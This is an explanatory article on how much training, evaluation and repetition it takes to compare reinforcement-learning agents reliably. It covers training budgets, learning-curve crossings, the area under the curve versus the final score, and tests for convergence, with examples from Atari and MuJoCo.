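# How Much Training and Evaluation It Takes to Compare Reinforcement-Learning Agents Reliably

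## What is measured when two agents are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari video games, control simulated robots and, more recently, improve language models. To find out which of two methods is better, they train agents with each and compare the reward those agents collect.

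Comparing two reinforcement-learning agents is harder than comparing two supervised models, which learn from one fixed set of labelled examples and are tested on another. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so an early difference in behaviour changes what it sees next, and two agents with the same training procedure can end up very different. The result of the comparison also depends on how long the agents train, how many attempts at the task researchers average over, how many times they repeat the training, and whether they count the reward earned during training or only the trained agent's performance.

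### One task, step by step

The guide *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) starts with a small maze. The agent observes its own coordinates and picks a direction. The maze, which is the environment, moves the agent a fixed distance plus some random noise, then returns a reward of 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. An environment step is one action together with the environment's response. An episode is one attempt, from the starting point to the goal; in other tasks it may end in failure or at a time limit. In the widely used software interface that *Gymnasium* (2024) describes, "reset" begins an episode and "step" executes one action.

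The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. In the maze a plain sum would be useless, since an agent that wanders for 1,000 steps would earn the same 1 as an agent that walks to the goal in 15. Patterson and colleagues therefore discount later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T

Here T is the number of steps in the episode and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay. Patterson and colleagues calculate the value of the best possible episode, which is 15 steps long, as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86. (Strictly, the formula has an exponent of 14 and gives 0.87.) By the same calculation, an episode of 100 steps has a value of 0.37, and one of 1,000 steps has a value of almost zero.

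Discounting is sometimes part of the learning algorithm rather than the task. In Atari games, agents usually learn from discounted rewards, while researchers score them by the undiscounted total, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Patterson and colleagues advise leaving this kind of discount out of the return that a paper reports.

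The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In the maze, the agent keeps an estimate of the return it can expect from each action at each place. Four times out of five it takes the action with the highest estimate, and one time in five it picks at random. These random picks are called exploration. Without them, the agent might never try an action better than the ones it already rates highly. As rewards come in, the algorithm corrects the estimates, which gives the agent a new policy.

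Training thus produces a long sequence of policies. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as a loop: start from a random policy π₀, let it act for some number of steps, update it with the data collected, and repeat until the training budget runs out. The quality of any policy π in the sequence is its expected return,

f(π) = E[G],

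where the average runs over all the starting states the task may present and over the chance events within each episode. In most tasks nobody can calculate f(π) exactly. Researchers estimate it by the mean return over a finite number of episodes.

A learning curve plots return against training steps. In one 30,000-step training run in the maze, the agent reached the goal by chance in under 200 steps in its first episode. Its next episode took so long that the return was effectively zero. By the end of training, it reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, with returns between 0.84 and 0.86.

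A plot comparing how two agents learn should count steps on its horizontal axis, because counting episodes can mislead. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. In the second episode, the first agent looks like the faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Machado and colleagues note that good play makes episodes longer in many Atari games, so an agent that improves early gets more training data from the same number of episodes. Atari researchers now mostly count game frames. Agents commonly repeat each action for four or five frames, so 100 million frames may include only 25 million decisions.

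### Algorithms, agents and runs

People who compare agents usually want to know about the algorithms that produced them, rather than the individual agents. Patterson and colleagues explain the difference with rats in a maze, where an agent corresponds to one rat. An algorithm is a procedure that produces agents by setting their initial state and the rules by which they learn. Most algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the size of each update, that a person chooses before training. An algorithm with all its hyperparameters fixed corresponds to a subspecies, the common laboratory rat, and an algorithm with hyperparameters still open corresponds to the whole species. To find out how fast its subspecies learns mazes, a laboratory averages over many rats, because any one of them may be unusually lazy or ill-tempered.

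Ten agents from one configuration of an algorithm are therefore evidence about that configuration, but only weak evidence about the algorithm in general. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN, a well-known algorithm described below, could fail with its default settings on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task, but perform very well after a little tuning. A researcher who tunes a new method and leaves its rival at the default settings may measure the effect of the tuning rather than a difference between the methods.

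A run is one complete training of an agent from scratch. Its random seed is the number the computer uses to generate the run's random choices. Patterson and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to two causes, which they liken to nature and nurture. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so agents differ before they have seen any data. Each agent then gets different experience, because the environment may be noisy and the exploratory actions differ. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents in the maze with identical settings, the best and the worst learned at very different speeds.

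An experimenter chooses three numbers. The number of training steps in each run affects whether the ranking would change with longer training. The number of evaluation episodes for each policy affects how closely the measured average matches that policy's true expected return. The number of runs affects how closely the average over the agents in the experiment matches the average over all the agents the method could produce.

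A thousand test episodes will measure one agent's quality precisely, but they won't show how good the agent from the next seed is, so extra episodes can't make up for too few seeds. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) used 10 run seeds for each condition and three evaluation episodes for each seed. Episodes from the same run are not independent, so for its reward figures the study averaged each seed's three episodes and computed the uncertainty from the 10 averages. Treating the results as 30 separate observations could have made the error bars too narrow. For one group of tasks, MineSweeper, the study does report intervals over 30 evaluation episodes, and these could be too narrow for that reason.

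### Algorithms and test suites

A few algorithms appear in most experiments on this subject. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return of each action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of Atari games. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update may move it from the previous policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) as a simpler alternative. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a policy with no built-in randomness for continuous actions such as motor torques, and uses a second network to estimate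 returns. SAC (soft actor-critic) also pairs a policy with return estimates, but it adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent exploring. TRPO and PPO learn from data that the current policy has just collected, whereas DQN, DDPG and SAC also store and reuse older data, so they can often learn from fewer environment steps.

These comparisons use few test suites. MuJoCo is a physics engine, but researchers also use the name for a set of simulated robot tasks that run on it, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) used these tasks to study results that others could not reproduce. The DeepMind Control Suite runs on the same engine. Nearly all its tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns on those tasks lie between 0 and 1,000 (Tassa,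 Doron and colleagues, 2018, *DeepMind Control Suite*). "Atari" means the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of about 60 Atari 2600 games in which the return is the game score.

The same lead can be large on one task and small on another. A lead of 100 points is a tenth of the range in the Control Suite. It is small on HalfCheetah, where average returns can run into the thousands, but large on Swimmer, where the four algorithms that Henderson and colleagues tested averaged between 31 and 214. To combine results from several tasks into one figure, researchers have to rescale the returns first. If the worst and best possible returns are known, Patterson and colleagues suggest rescaling each return G to (G − G_worst) / (G_best − G_worst), which is 0 for the worst possible return and 1 for the best.

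Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the variant with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, for instance by running a unit test on its code. The language model is the policy, an episode is one answer or one multi-step task, and the return is often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The same uncertainties arise in this setting. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical training runs of a model with 8 billion parameters whose test scores differed by about 1.6 points on tasks like those in training and 2.0 points on unfamiliar ones. These figures are rough because there were only three runs and their settings differed slightly. Even without retraining, the success rate from a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes in *On Randomness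 in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers six combinations of language model and supporting software. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating a model's training with new seeds produced about twice as much variance as the sampling of test questions. A lead of a point or two, based on one training run and one test of each method, is well within this variation.

### Reward while learning, or the policy at the end

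Even with unlimited runs and episodes, an experimenter would have to decide what "better" means. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, separate two aims that papers often fail to distinguish. Suppose an agent learns while controlling the chemical dosing at a water treatment plant. Every bad dose costs money or damages equipment, including the doses it tries only to explore, so the agent is judged by the reward it collects while learning. This is the online view. Now suppose an engineer has a simulation of an unbuilt plant and wants a good controller for that plant. Failures in the simulator use only computing time, so the agent is judged only by the quality of the policy that training produces. This is the policy-optimisation view.

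For the online view, researchers average the agent's returns over all of training, or report the area under the learning curve, which carries the same information when the number of steps is fixed. The maze run described earlier scores 0.827, a little below the 0.86 of a perfect policy, because the average includes its early wandering. For the policy-optimisation view, researchers freeze the policy, usually switch exploration off, and average its return over separate test episodes. Here a sensible report also gives the total computation used, since a simulator, unlike a water plant, can run in many copies at once.

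The same learning curve can be judged good or bad depending on how the agent will be used. Vandergrift and colleagues show an agent whose return climbs to a respectable level and then deteriorates as training continues. An engineer with a simulator would save the policy at its peak and be satisfied. At the water plant, the same agent would be a failure because its performance would decline while it was in use.

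Some cases fall between the two aims. An engineer may supervise a factory robot through its first weeks, so that only the reward after that period matters. A researcher who cares about learning in the field may still want to know how good the policy would be if learning stopped today. Vandergrift and colleagues allow for both cases. They ask researchers to state their aim and keep to the restrictions it implies. For example, an agent meant to learn in the field should train in a single copy of the simulator. They observe that most papers using DQN, DDPG or SAC report test episodes with a frozen policy, and that it is often unclear which of the two aims a paper has.

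The choice of performance measure can change which agent wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, and ACER, which reuses stored data. They scored the same training runs in two ways. By average return over all of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average return over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. Each game had only three runs per algorithm, so some of these wins are probably luck, and the last 100 episodes of training are only a stand-in for a proper test of the final policy. Still, the results suggest that PPO tended to learn faster and ACER tended to be ahead when training stopped.

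## How the length of training changes which agent wins

If one agent learns faster but another eventually scores higher, the winner depends on when training stops. A comparison therefore holds only for a particular training budget (the number of environment steps or amount of computation each run receives), and means little unless the researcher reports that budget.

### Two learning curves that cross

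Suppose methods A and B have these average returns after t million steps of training:

A(t) = 800 × (1 − exp(−t/0.5))

B(t) = 1000 × (1 − exp(−t/2))

Both methods start with a return of zero. A levels off at 800 and reaches 63% of that in its first 0.5 million steps. B levels off at 1,000 but takes 2 million steps to reach 63% of that. These curves are invented and, unlike real ones, have no noise. The table gives each method's return when training stops and its average return over all of training.

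| Steps per run | A at the end | B at the end | A, average over training | B, average over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 692 | 393 | 454 | 213 |
| 3.2 million | 799 | 798 | 675 | 501 |
| 5 million | 800 | 918 | 720 | 633 |
| 10 million | 800 | 993 | 760 | 801 |

A researcher who stops at 1 million steps can say that A reaches a much higher return by then. That is useful to someone whose robot can practise for only 1 million steps, but it doesn't show that A is the better method in general or that B cannot learn the task. B is still gaining about 300 points per million steps at that point, compared with about 220 for A. A researcher who stops at 5 million steps can recommend B to anyone who can train for that many steps, but cannot say that B learns faster.

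The curves cross near 3.2 million steps. If training stopped there, A and B would be tied even though they differ at almost every other training length, and extra runs would only confirm the tie. A would be ahead by 21 points at 3 million steps, and B would be ahead by 27 at 3.5 million.

Longer training can also change which of two real agents is ahead. Machado and colleagues trained DQN on 60 Atari games alongside Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that they combined with hand-designed image features instead of a neural network. In the game Beam Rider, Sarsa led by 1,149 to 694 after 10 million frames, but DQN led by 4,552 to 1,851 after 50 million. DQN also overtook Sarsa between those two points in Seaquest and Space Invaders, although at 200 million frames its lead in these two games was small compared with the variation between its five runs. Over all 60 games, DQN was ahead in fewer than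 20% at 10 million frames, and the two methods were about level at 100 million. DQN trails early partly because it must first learn from raw pixels what to look for on the screen. In Asterix, however, Sarsa led at every point they reported.

### Early learning, attainable performance and stability

Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to choose the length of an experiment to suit their question. A short experiment measures early learning, a longer one tests whether the agent can get close to the best possible performance in a reasonable number of steps, and a very long one tests whether it stays there. Unlike the invented curves above, real learning curves can fall. In three of the 60 Atari games, including Centipede, Sarsa scored significantly lower after 200 million frames than after 100 million.

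Whether a given number of steps is short or long depends on the method as well as the task. After 1 million steps, for example, A has reached 86% of its final level but B only 39%. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest running an agent for longer than planned to see whether its return levels off. A researcher interested in early learning can then report a shorter stretch, knowing that it covers only the early part of learning.

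They also warn against simply reusing the training length from previous work. Keeping the old length lets a researcher compare a new agent with published scores without retraining the old agents, but it may hide the difference that the new study is about. If two methods both level off at a score of 800 and one gets there ten times faster, a long enough experiment will show a tie.

### Counting steps and limiting episodes

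Setting the training budget in steps rather than episodes gives every agent the same amount of experience. It also makes computing time more predictable, since an agent that gets lost can't prolong the experiment. The budget will usually run out mid-episode. Some researchers stop there, and others let the episode finish, which Machado and colleagues say typically adds a negligible number of frames.

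Most experimenters limit the length of each episode, even when they set the budget in steps. In the Atari game Tennis, for example, an agent could otherwise play forever by refusing to serve. When an episode reaches the limit, the software puts the agent back at the start, which frees it if it was stuck. A short limit therefore helps a struggling agent and hides how badly it was doing.

Patterson and colleagues measured the effect of episode limits on Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. They trained EQRC, an algorithm that uses neural networks, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Under the shorter limits, its average return looked much better and the differences between runs looked much smaller. The original version had no early limit, and agents spent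 an average of a few thousand steps on their first episode. A widely used later version introduced the limit of 200, which made the task easier.

A time limit can even reverse a comparison. Suppose one trained car always reaches the top in 150 steps. Another takes 100 steps nine times out of ten, and otherwise gets stuck until the limit. With limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, the first car's average return is always −150. The second car averages −110, −140 and −1,090, so it appears better under the first two limits and worse under the third. Patterson and colleagues recommend a large limit that is still smaller than the training budget, so that one unlucky episode can't use up a whole run.

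### How Atari budgets changed

The first standard Atari experiment set the length of training in episodes. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, then switched learning off and averaged its score over 500 more. They repeated this 30 times for each game. An episode ended after five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, if the game wasn't already over. Training could therefore last up to 90 million frames, but an agent whose games lasted one minute would get only 18 million.

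The team that introduced DQN in 2015 trained it for 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play. This became the usual amount of training because later researchers wanted to compare their scores with DQN's. Each run took so much computation that researchers did fewer of them. The original DQN results came from a single run per game, whereas Bellemare and colleagues had used 30.

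Machado and colleagues kept 200 million frames as the longest budget but proposed also reporting scores at 10, 50 and 100 million. At each point they averaged the scores from the last 100 training episodes. The intermediate scores show how fast an agent learns, and they let researchers with less computing power compare agents fairly at an earlier point. They also show that later training sometimes adds little. DQN scored significantly higher at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only 18 of the 60 games, although with five runs per game the test could easily have missed real gains.

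In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) later set a much smaller budget of 102,400 steps per game, or 114 minutes of play, because they wanted agents to learn about as quickly as people do. Their method, SimPLe, learns to predict the next screen and then trains a policy inside this simulated game. With the small budget, it learned faster than PPO and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) on nearly all of the 26 games. Its advantage faded with more training, and PPO had caught up by 500,000 steps.

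Even at 100,000 steps, the result depended on Rainbow's settings. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow to do well at 1 million steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adjusted it for 100,000. Rainbow's original settings made it collect 20,000 steps of experience, a fifth of the smaller budget, before it began to learn. Van Hasselt and colleagues cut this to 1,600, made the agent update its network after every step rather than every fourth, and changed how many steps ahead each update covered. The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe and reported that each method was ahead in 13 games. SimPLe's large apparent advantage had shrunk to roughly a tie once both methods had settings suited to 100,000 steps.

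Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how well settings carry over from one training budget to another. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on 26 games, with five runs per setting, and compared results at 100,000 steps and 40 million frames. Most of the settings that were best for the short budget were not best for the long one. For one hyperparameter, a small constant that mainly prevents numerical errors, the order of the best values switched. These experiments compare settings of an algorithm rather than different algorithms, but they show that if a researcher moves two methods to a new budget without retuning them, the result may mostly reflect which method's old settings happen to suit that budget.

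Recent papers still use very different training budgets. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists Atari experiments of 100,000 steps and of 4, 40, 100 and 200 million frames. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained their agent, Wayfarer, for 200 million frames with five runs per game, and scored each run by its average return over the last 10% of training. To test the contribution of individual components, they used 100 million frames and three runs. Their episodes could last 30 minutes, six times the limit used in 2012, so scores from the two protocols may not be comparable. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) used the 100,000-step budget for Atari. For the robot tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, it used 500,000 steps when the agent received measurements of the robot's body and 1 million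 when it received images.

Researchers usually state the large Atari budget in frames and the small one in agent steps, which can make the ratio between them look four times larger than it is. At four frames per step, the 200-million-frame budget is 50 million steps, or 500 times the small budget of 100,000 steps.

### Equal steps, equal computation or equal time

Two agents that have taken the same number of steps may have used very different amounts of computation. SimPLe took about 15 million steps in its simulated game in addition to its 100,000 real ones. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports how long two newer agents of this kind took to train at the 100,000-step budget on the same graphics card. DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours per game, and DIAMOND took 145 to 150, more than 30 times as long. Each run of 40 million frames by Obando-Ceron and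 colleagues took one or two days. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, but a researcher with limited computing time could apparently give a method that needs less computation per step 100 times as much experience as DIAMOND and still finish sooner.

In the invented curves, A wins by 692 to 393 when both agents train for 1 million steps. But if each step of A takes four times as much computation as a step of B, the same computation lets B train for 4 million steps, and B wins by 865 to 692. When A trains for 1 million steps and B gets the same computation, B wins if a step of A takes more than about 2.4 times as much computation as a step of B.

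Comparing agents after equal numbers of steps is fair when experience is scarce, as it is for a physical robot or a water plant. When a simulator can generate experience easily and only the final policy matters, equal computation is fairer. Equal wall-clock time (elapsed hours) suits someone with one machine and a deadline, but the results carry over poorly to other laboratories because they depend on the hardware and on how well the programmers optimised each method. Equal time also favours agents that can collect experience in parallel. DreamerV3 plays several copies of a game at once and Wayfarer only one, so they could collect very different numbers of frames in the same time. Researchers who match one of these quantities can still report the other two, so that readers with different constraints can judge the results.

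### The final score and the area under the curve

The area under the learning curve, or equivalently the average return over training, measures performance throughout training rather than only at the end. In the example, B has the higher return from 3.2 million steps onwards, but its average over training doesn't overtake A's until about 7.8 million. With a budget of 5 million steps, B therefore wins by final return, 918 to 800, and A wins by average return, 720 to 633. Researchers who use the area still have to choose a budget, because the winner by area also changes with the budget.

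When Lintunen and Machado replaced the average over the last 10% of training with the area under the curve, Rainbow and IQN, another descendant of DQN, swapped places in their ranking. Both agents' data came from the same published collection, so differences in the experimental set-up are unlikely to explain the swap. Wayfarer also moved from roughly matching DreamerV3 to doing as well or better on every summary measure. The evidence covers only ten games, which the benchmark's designers picked because progress on them had been slow.

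Machado and colleagues object that the area under the learning curve can favor an agent that learns something and then loses it. In Centipede, Sarsa reached a high score early on and then collapsed, while DQN never scored as high but was more stable. Sarsa looks much better by area, though few people would want the agent it ended up as. The area also can't distinguish steady progress from large swings with the same average. Machado and colleagues prefer to report the average score over the last episodes at several points in training, which reveals a collapse and still gives some idea of how fast the agent learns. But if an agent is judged by its reward while learning, early success counts even if it doesn't last.

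### Whether the choice of budget is arbitrary

A researcher whose method loses at 5 million training steps can always reply that it would have won at 1 million or 50 million. Castro suspects that researchers choose most experiment lengths based on the computing power they have, and somewhat arbitrarily. He asks them to state the length and explain how it relates to their research question. If no training length is special, though, it may seem that no comparison can settle which agent is better.

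Reporting results at several budgets answers most of this objection. "A is better up to about 3 million steps, and B is better after that" is more useful than naming a winner, and it doesn't depend on where the experimenter stopped. It often requires no extra training, because a run of 10 million steps passes through 1 million and 5 million on the way. Machado and colleagues also published their complete learning curves so others could compare agents at any point up to 200 million frames. Researchers should choose the reporting points before they see the results, or they may be tempted to show only those where their method leads.

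Scores from partway through a long run show how well one configuration is doing at each point, but they can understate what the algorithm could achieve with a smaller training budget. Some agents change their settings on a schedule that depends on the planned length of training. Wayfarer, for instance, gradually raises one setting from 0.4 to 1.0 over the course of training, so halfway through a long run it may differ from an agent trained on a schedule half as long. An agent's settings may also suit only the full length, as Rainbow's did. To find out how well the algorithm can do with a smaller budget, a researcher has to retune and retrain the agent for that budget, as van Hasselt and colleagues did with Rainbow.

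## How to tell from a learning curve that training has converged

A researcher who wants to report how good an agent eventually becomes, rather than how good it is at an arbitrary step, needs to know when its return has stopped rising. Most people judge this by eye and say that training has converged if the learning curve has been flat for a long time. This judgement can be wrong because smoothing has changed the shape of the curve, because one line summarizes many runs, or because the return was about to rise again.

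### What convergence means

Let f(π_t) be the expected return of the policy after t training steps, T the last step at which anyone has measured it, and ε an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The convergence point is the earliest step c at which

max f(π_t) − f(π_c) < ε,

where the maximum runs over all steps t from c to T. After c, no policy in the run beats the one at c by more than the usual ups and downs. The researcher chooses both ε and T, and a run that has converged when T is 5 million steps may turn out not to have converged when T is 10 million. The definition also allows the return to fall. A run is stable as well as converged if its return never drops more than ε below f(π_c).

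The return can converge while the weights of the policy's neural network keep changing. Many different sets of weights produce the same actions, and an agent with two equally good routes through a maze can switch between them forever without affecting its return. The return can also level off when the agent could still improve with larger updates, because many training programs shrink each update towards zero as training nears its planned end, and the weights then stop changing.

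An agent can converge on a poor policy. In the maze, an agent that settled on a detour of 100 steps would level off at 0.37 instead of 0.86, but its curve would look as flat as that of an agent on the shortest route. A flat stretch may also be a temporary plateau that ends when the agent discovers something new, and until then the curve looks the same as it would if training had converged.

### Evaluation intervals, bins and moving averages

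Testing every policy would take a lot of computation, so researchers usually test one at regular intervals. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, runs five test episodes every 10,000 steps by default. In the seven tasks that Echevarrieta and colleagues studied, PPO updated its policy between 5 and 20 times in each such interval. If the return fell and recovered between two tests, the curve would not show the drop. The interval also limits how precisely anyone can tell when training converged.

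Plotting the returns of training episodes requires no separate tests, but those episodes end at irregular steps. Patterson and colleagues plot each episode's return across all the steps of that episode, so their curve for the maze looks like a staircase. The curve stays flat at zero for a long stretch near the start because the agent's second episode was very long, so this flatness is not evidence of convergence.

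Binning puts runs on a common time axis. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each run into 100 equal intervals and plot the mean return of the episodes in each interval. Their PPO runs lasted 10 million steps, so each point covers 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes if each lasts the full 1,000 steps. If returns collapsed for ten of those episodes, the plotted point would fall by only a tenth of the actual drop.

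A moving average replaces each point with the mean of the last few. Suppose an agent's return has been steady at 900 and suddenly drops to 300. A moving average over ten evaluations falls by only 60 points per evaluation, to 780 after two, 600 after five and 300 after ten. If the agent recovers after two bad evaluations, the curve never goes below 780, and a reader may mistake the dip for noise. Smoothing also makes convergence look later than it was, because the average keeps rising for up to ten evaluations after the return has levelled off.

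In real training runs, Echevarrieta and colleagues compared two estimates of the return with a reference based on 500 test episodes per policy. One estimate averaged the last 50 training episodes, and the other used only five separate test episodes. The five-episode estimate followed the reference closely, including its drops. The training average was smoother and often rose steadily while the reference went up and down. When drops did appear in the training average, they tended to be late and too small. Smoothing is only part of the reason, but it contributes because the last 50 episodes may come from several older policies. A researcher looking for convergence should therefore plot the unsmoothed evaluations, if only as faint dots behind the smoothed line.

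### Why an average over runs can mislead

Suppose ten runs each jump from a return of 0 to 900, the first run at evaluation 1, the second at evaluation 2, and so on. Their mean rises in a straight line by 90 points per evaluation and levels off at evaluation 10. A reader would conclude that the method learns gradually, although every run improved in a single jump. If the last three runs never jump, the mean levels off at 630 after evaluation 7. The method then looks as if it has converged to middling performance, although seven of the agents are excellent and three have learned nothing.

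Tanaka and Mahmood found a similar pattern when they trained PPO 100 times on pendulum-swingup, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite. About 30% of the runs failed. The mean curve and the shaded band of one standard deviation around it followed a trend that no single run showed. Patterson and colleagues also trained DQN 50 times on Mountain Car and found that the return of the run with median performance fluctuated much more from step to step than the mean curve did.

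Convergence is a property of one run, so it makes sense to apply any test to each run separately and report how many had converged by the end of training. Tanaka and Mahmood draw all the runs faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. With only five runs, those percentiles mean little, but five curves are easy enough to draw in full.

### A rule that divides a run into phases

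Echevarrieta and colleagues needed to sort thousands of policies by stage of training, so they wrote a rule that divides each run into initialisation, learning and convergence. They trained every agent for a full horizon T = 1.5 × t_max, where t_max is the agent's normal training budget. The rule uses a window w equal to 10% of T.

The rule starts by marking every point t at which the agent has not clearly improved yet:

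f(π_t) − min(0,t) < std(0,t).

Here min(0,t) and std(0,t) are the lowest return and the standard deviation of the returns from the start of the run up to t. The last marked point that has another marked point within the preceding w is the start of learning, a. The rule then marks every point that is already close to the best return still to come:

max(t,T) − f(π_t) < std(t,T).

This time the maximum and the standard deviation cover everything from t to the end of the extended run. Convergence starts at b, the earliest marked point that has another marked point within the next w. Requiring a second point prevents one lucky policy from setting the boundary. Finally, the rule adjusts a and b so that no phase is shorter than w. If no suitable point exists, a defaults to w and b to T − w.

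An invented run illustrates the condition for convergence. Its budget allows eight evaluations, which give returns of 100, 300, 450, 520, 500, 515, 505 and 510. Extending the run adds four more evaluations, in which the return either stays flat (515, 500, 510, 505) or rises (650, 790, 800, 795). In the table, the gap is the difference between each return and the best return from that point on.

| Evaluation | Return | Flat ending: gap | Flat ending: standard deviation | Rising ending: gap | Rising ending: standard deviation |
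|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450 | 70 | 19 | 350 | 134 |
| 4 | 520 | 0 | 7 | 280 | 131 |
| 5 | 500 | 15 | 6 | 300 | 133 |
| 6 | 515 | 0 | 5 | 285 | 132 |

Ten per cent of 12 evaluations rounds down to one, which is too short a window to be useful here, so this example uses w = 2. With the flat ending, evaluations 4 and 6 meet the condition and lie within two of each other, so convergence starts at evaluation 4. Evaluation 5 is part of the plateau but fails the condition, because one standard deviation is a strict allowance when the returns barely vary. With the rising ending, none of these four evaluations is close to meeting the condition. Only evaluation 11 meets it, and no other qualifying evaluation lies within two of it, so the rule sets the start of convergence to T − w, which is evaluation 10.

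The first eight returns are the same in both versions. A researcher who applied the rule to only those eight would date convergence to evaluation 4 in both cases, and in the second version would miss a gain of almost 300 points. The rule can confirm a plateau only in hindsight, because it depends on returns from after the plateau begins. Echevarrieta and colleagues used it to group their results after training had finished and did not propose it as a signal to stop.

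The rule assigns a convergence phase to every run, including runs that are still improving at the end, so a phase that starts at exactly T − w may mean that the run never converged. Echevarrieta and colleagues chose a 10% window because the resulting phases looked right on their curves, and they note that other data may need a different value.

Their results suggest that standard budgets are often too short for convergence. They trained PPO 30 times on each of seven tasks, with default budgets from a public collection of tuned settings. In six of the tasks, convergence started on average after the default budget had run out, at between 103% of the budget (HalfCheetah) and 128% (Lunar Lander). In Hopper, the average start was at 47%. The rule normally places the start of convergence no later than 135% of the budget, so the Lunar Lander average probably includes many runs that had not levelled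 off at all.

### A test to use during training

Someone deciding whether to stop a run can't see future returns. A workable substitute is to check whether the recent trend in returns is small compared with the noise, then train for longer and see whether the plateau holds.

The researcher begins by choosing Δ, the smallest gain worth waiting for, and fits a straight line to the last n evaluations. The line's slope, multiplied by n, predicts the gain over the next n evaluations. If s is the typical distance of the points from the line, that prediction has a margin of error of roughly

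± 7s / √n.

The run has reached a provisional plateau if the predicted gain plus the margin (two standard errors of the slope, multiplied by n) is less than Δ.

The margin matters because, when evaluations are noisy, the agent may still be improving even if the measured slope is zero. Suppose s is 30 points, Δ is 20 and the window holds 20 evaluations. The margin is then 47 points, so even with a slope of zero, the agent could be improving by more than twice the gain the researcher cares about. Reducing the margin to 20 points takes about 110 evaluations. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the 20 evaluations and run about five and a half times as many test episodes in each, if the noise comes from the episodes and not from real changes in the policy.

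Once the run passes, the researcher trains it for 50% longer with the same settings and compares the mean of the last n evaluations with the mean of the original window. With 110 evaluations in each window and s still at 30, the difference between the two means is uncertain by about 8 points. If the difference is clearly smaller than Δ, the plateau has held, and the researcher can conclude that training had converged by the start of the original window. In a comparison, both methods should get the extension, because otherwise the slower one receives more training.

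The test can declare a plateau too early. Its margin assumes that errors at neighbouring evaluations are independent, but each policy is a slightly changed copy of the one before, so several evaluations in a row may all be too high or too low. Checking after every evaluation also makes it more likely that some window will look flat by chance, which is a reason to fix a few checking points in advance. The test can also miss slow progress. An agent that gains 15 points per window stays below a Δ of 20 in every window, even though it gains 150 points over ten windows. If a schedule has reduced the size of the updates to zero, extending training without a new schedule will produce a flat curve even if the agent could still learn more.

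The slope test can also miss a real plateau. A window that includes the last part of the climb has a positive slope, and if a policy keeps swinging between good and bad, the margin may never become small enough. These errors only waste computing time, whereas stopping too early can change the result of a comparison.

### Plateaus that end badly, late or in the wrong place

An agent's learning curve can converge even though the agent hasn't learned the task. In the MuJoCo task Swimmer, a snake-like robot is supposed to propel itself through a fluid. Henderson and colleagues found that an agent can reach a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim properly. Its learning curve rises and levels off like that of a successful agent. Both the slope test and a longer run would correctly show convergence, because the return has stopped improving.

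Runs can agree closely and still all be stuck at a poor policy. PPO averaged 107 on Swimmer, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 101 to 118. TRPO was the only one of the four algorithms whose whole interval, 141 to 287, lay above the flailing level. A similar problem arises with Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. An agent that merely survives all 1,000 steps collects a return of roughly 1,000. Henderson and colleagues saw DDPG plateau at this level, while TRPO averaged 2,965 on the same task. To recognise such plateaus, a researcher needs information from outside the curve, such as the best known score or, as Henderson and colleagues recommend, a video of the agent.

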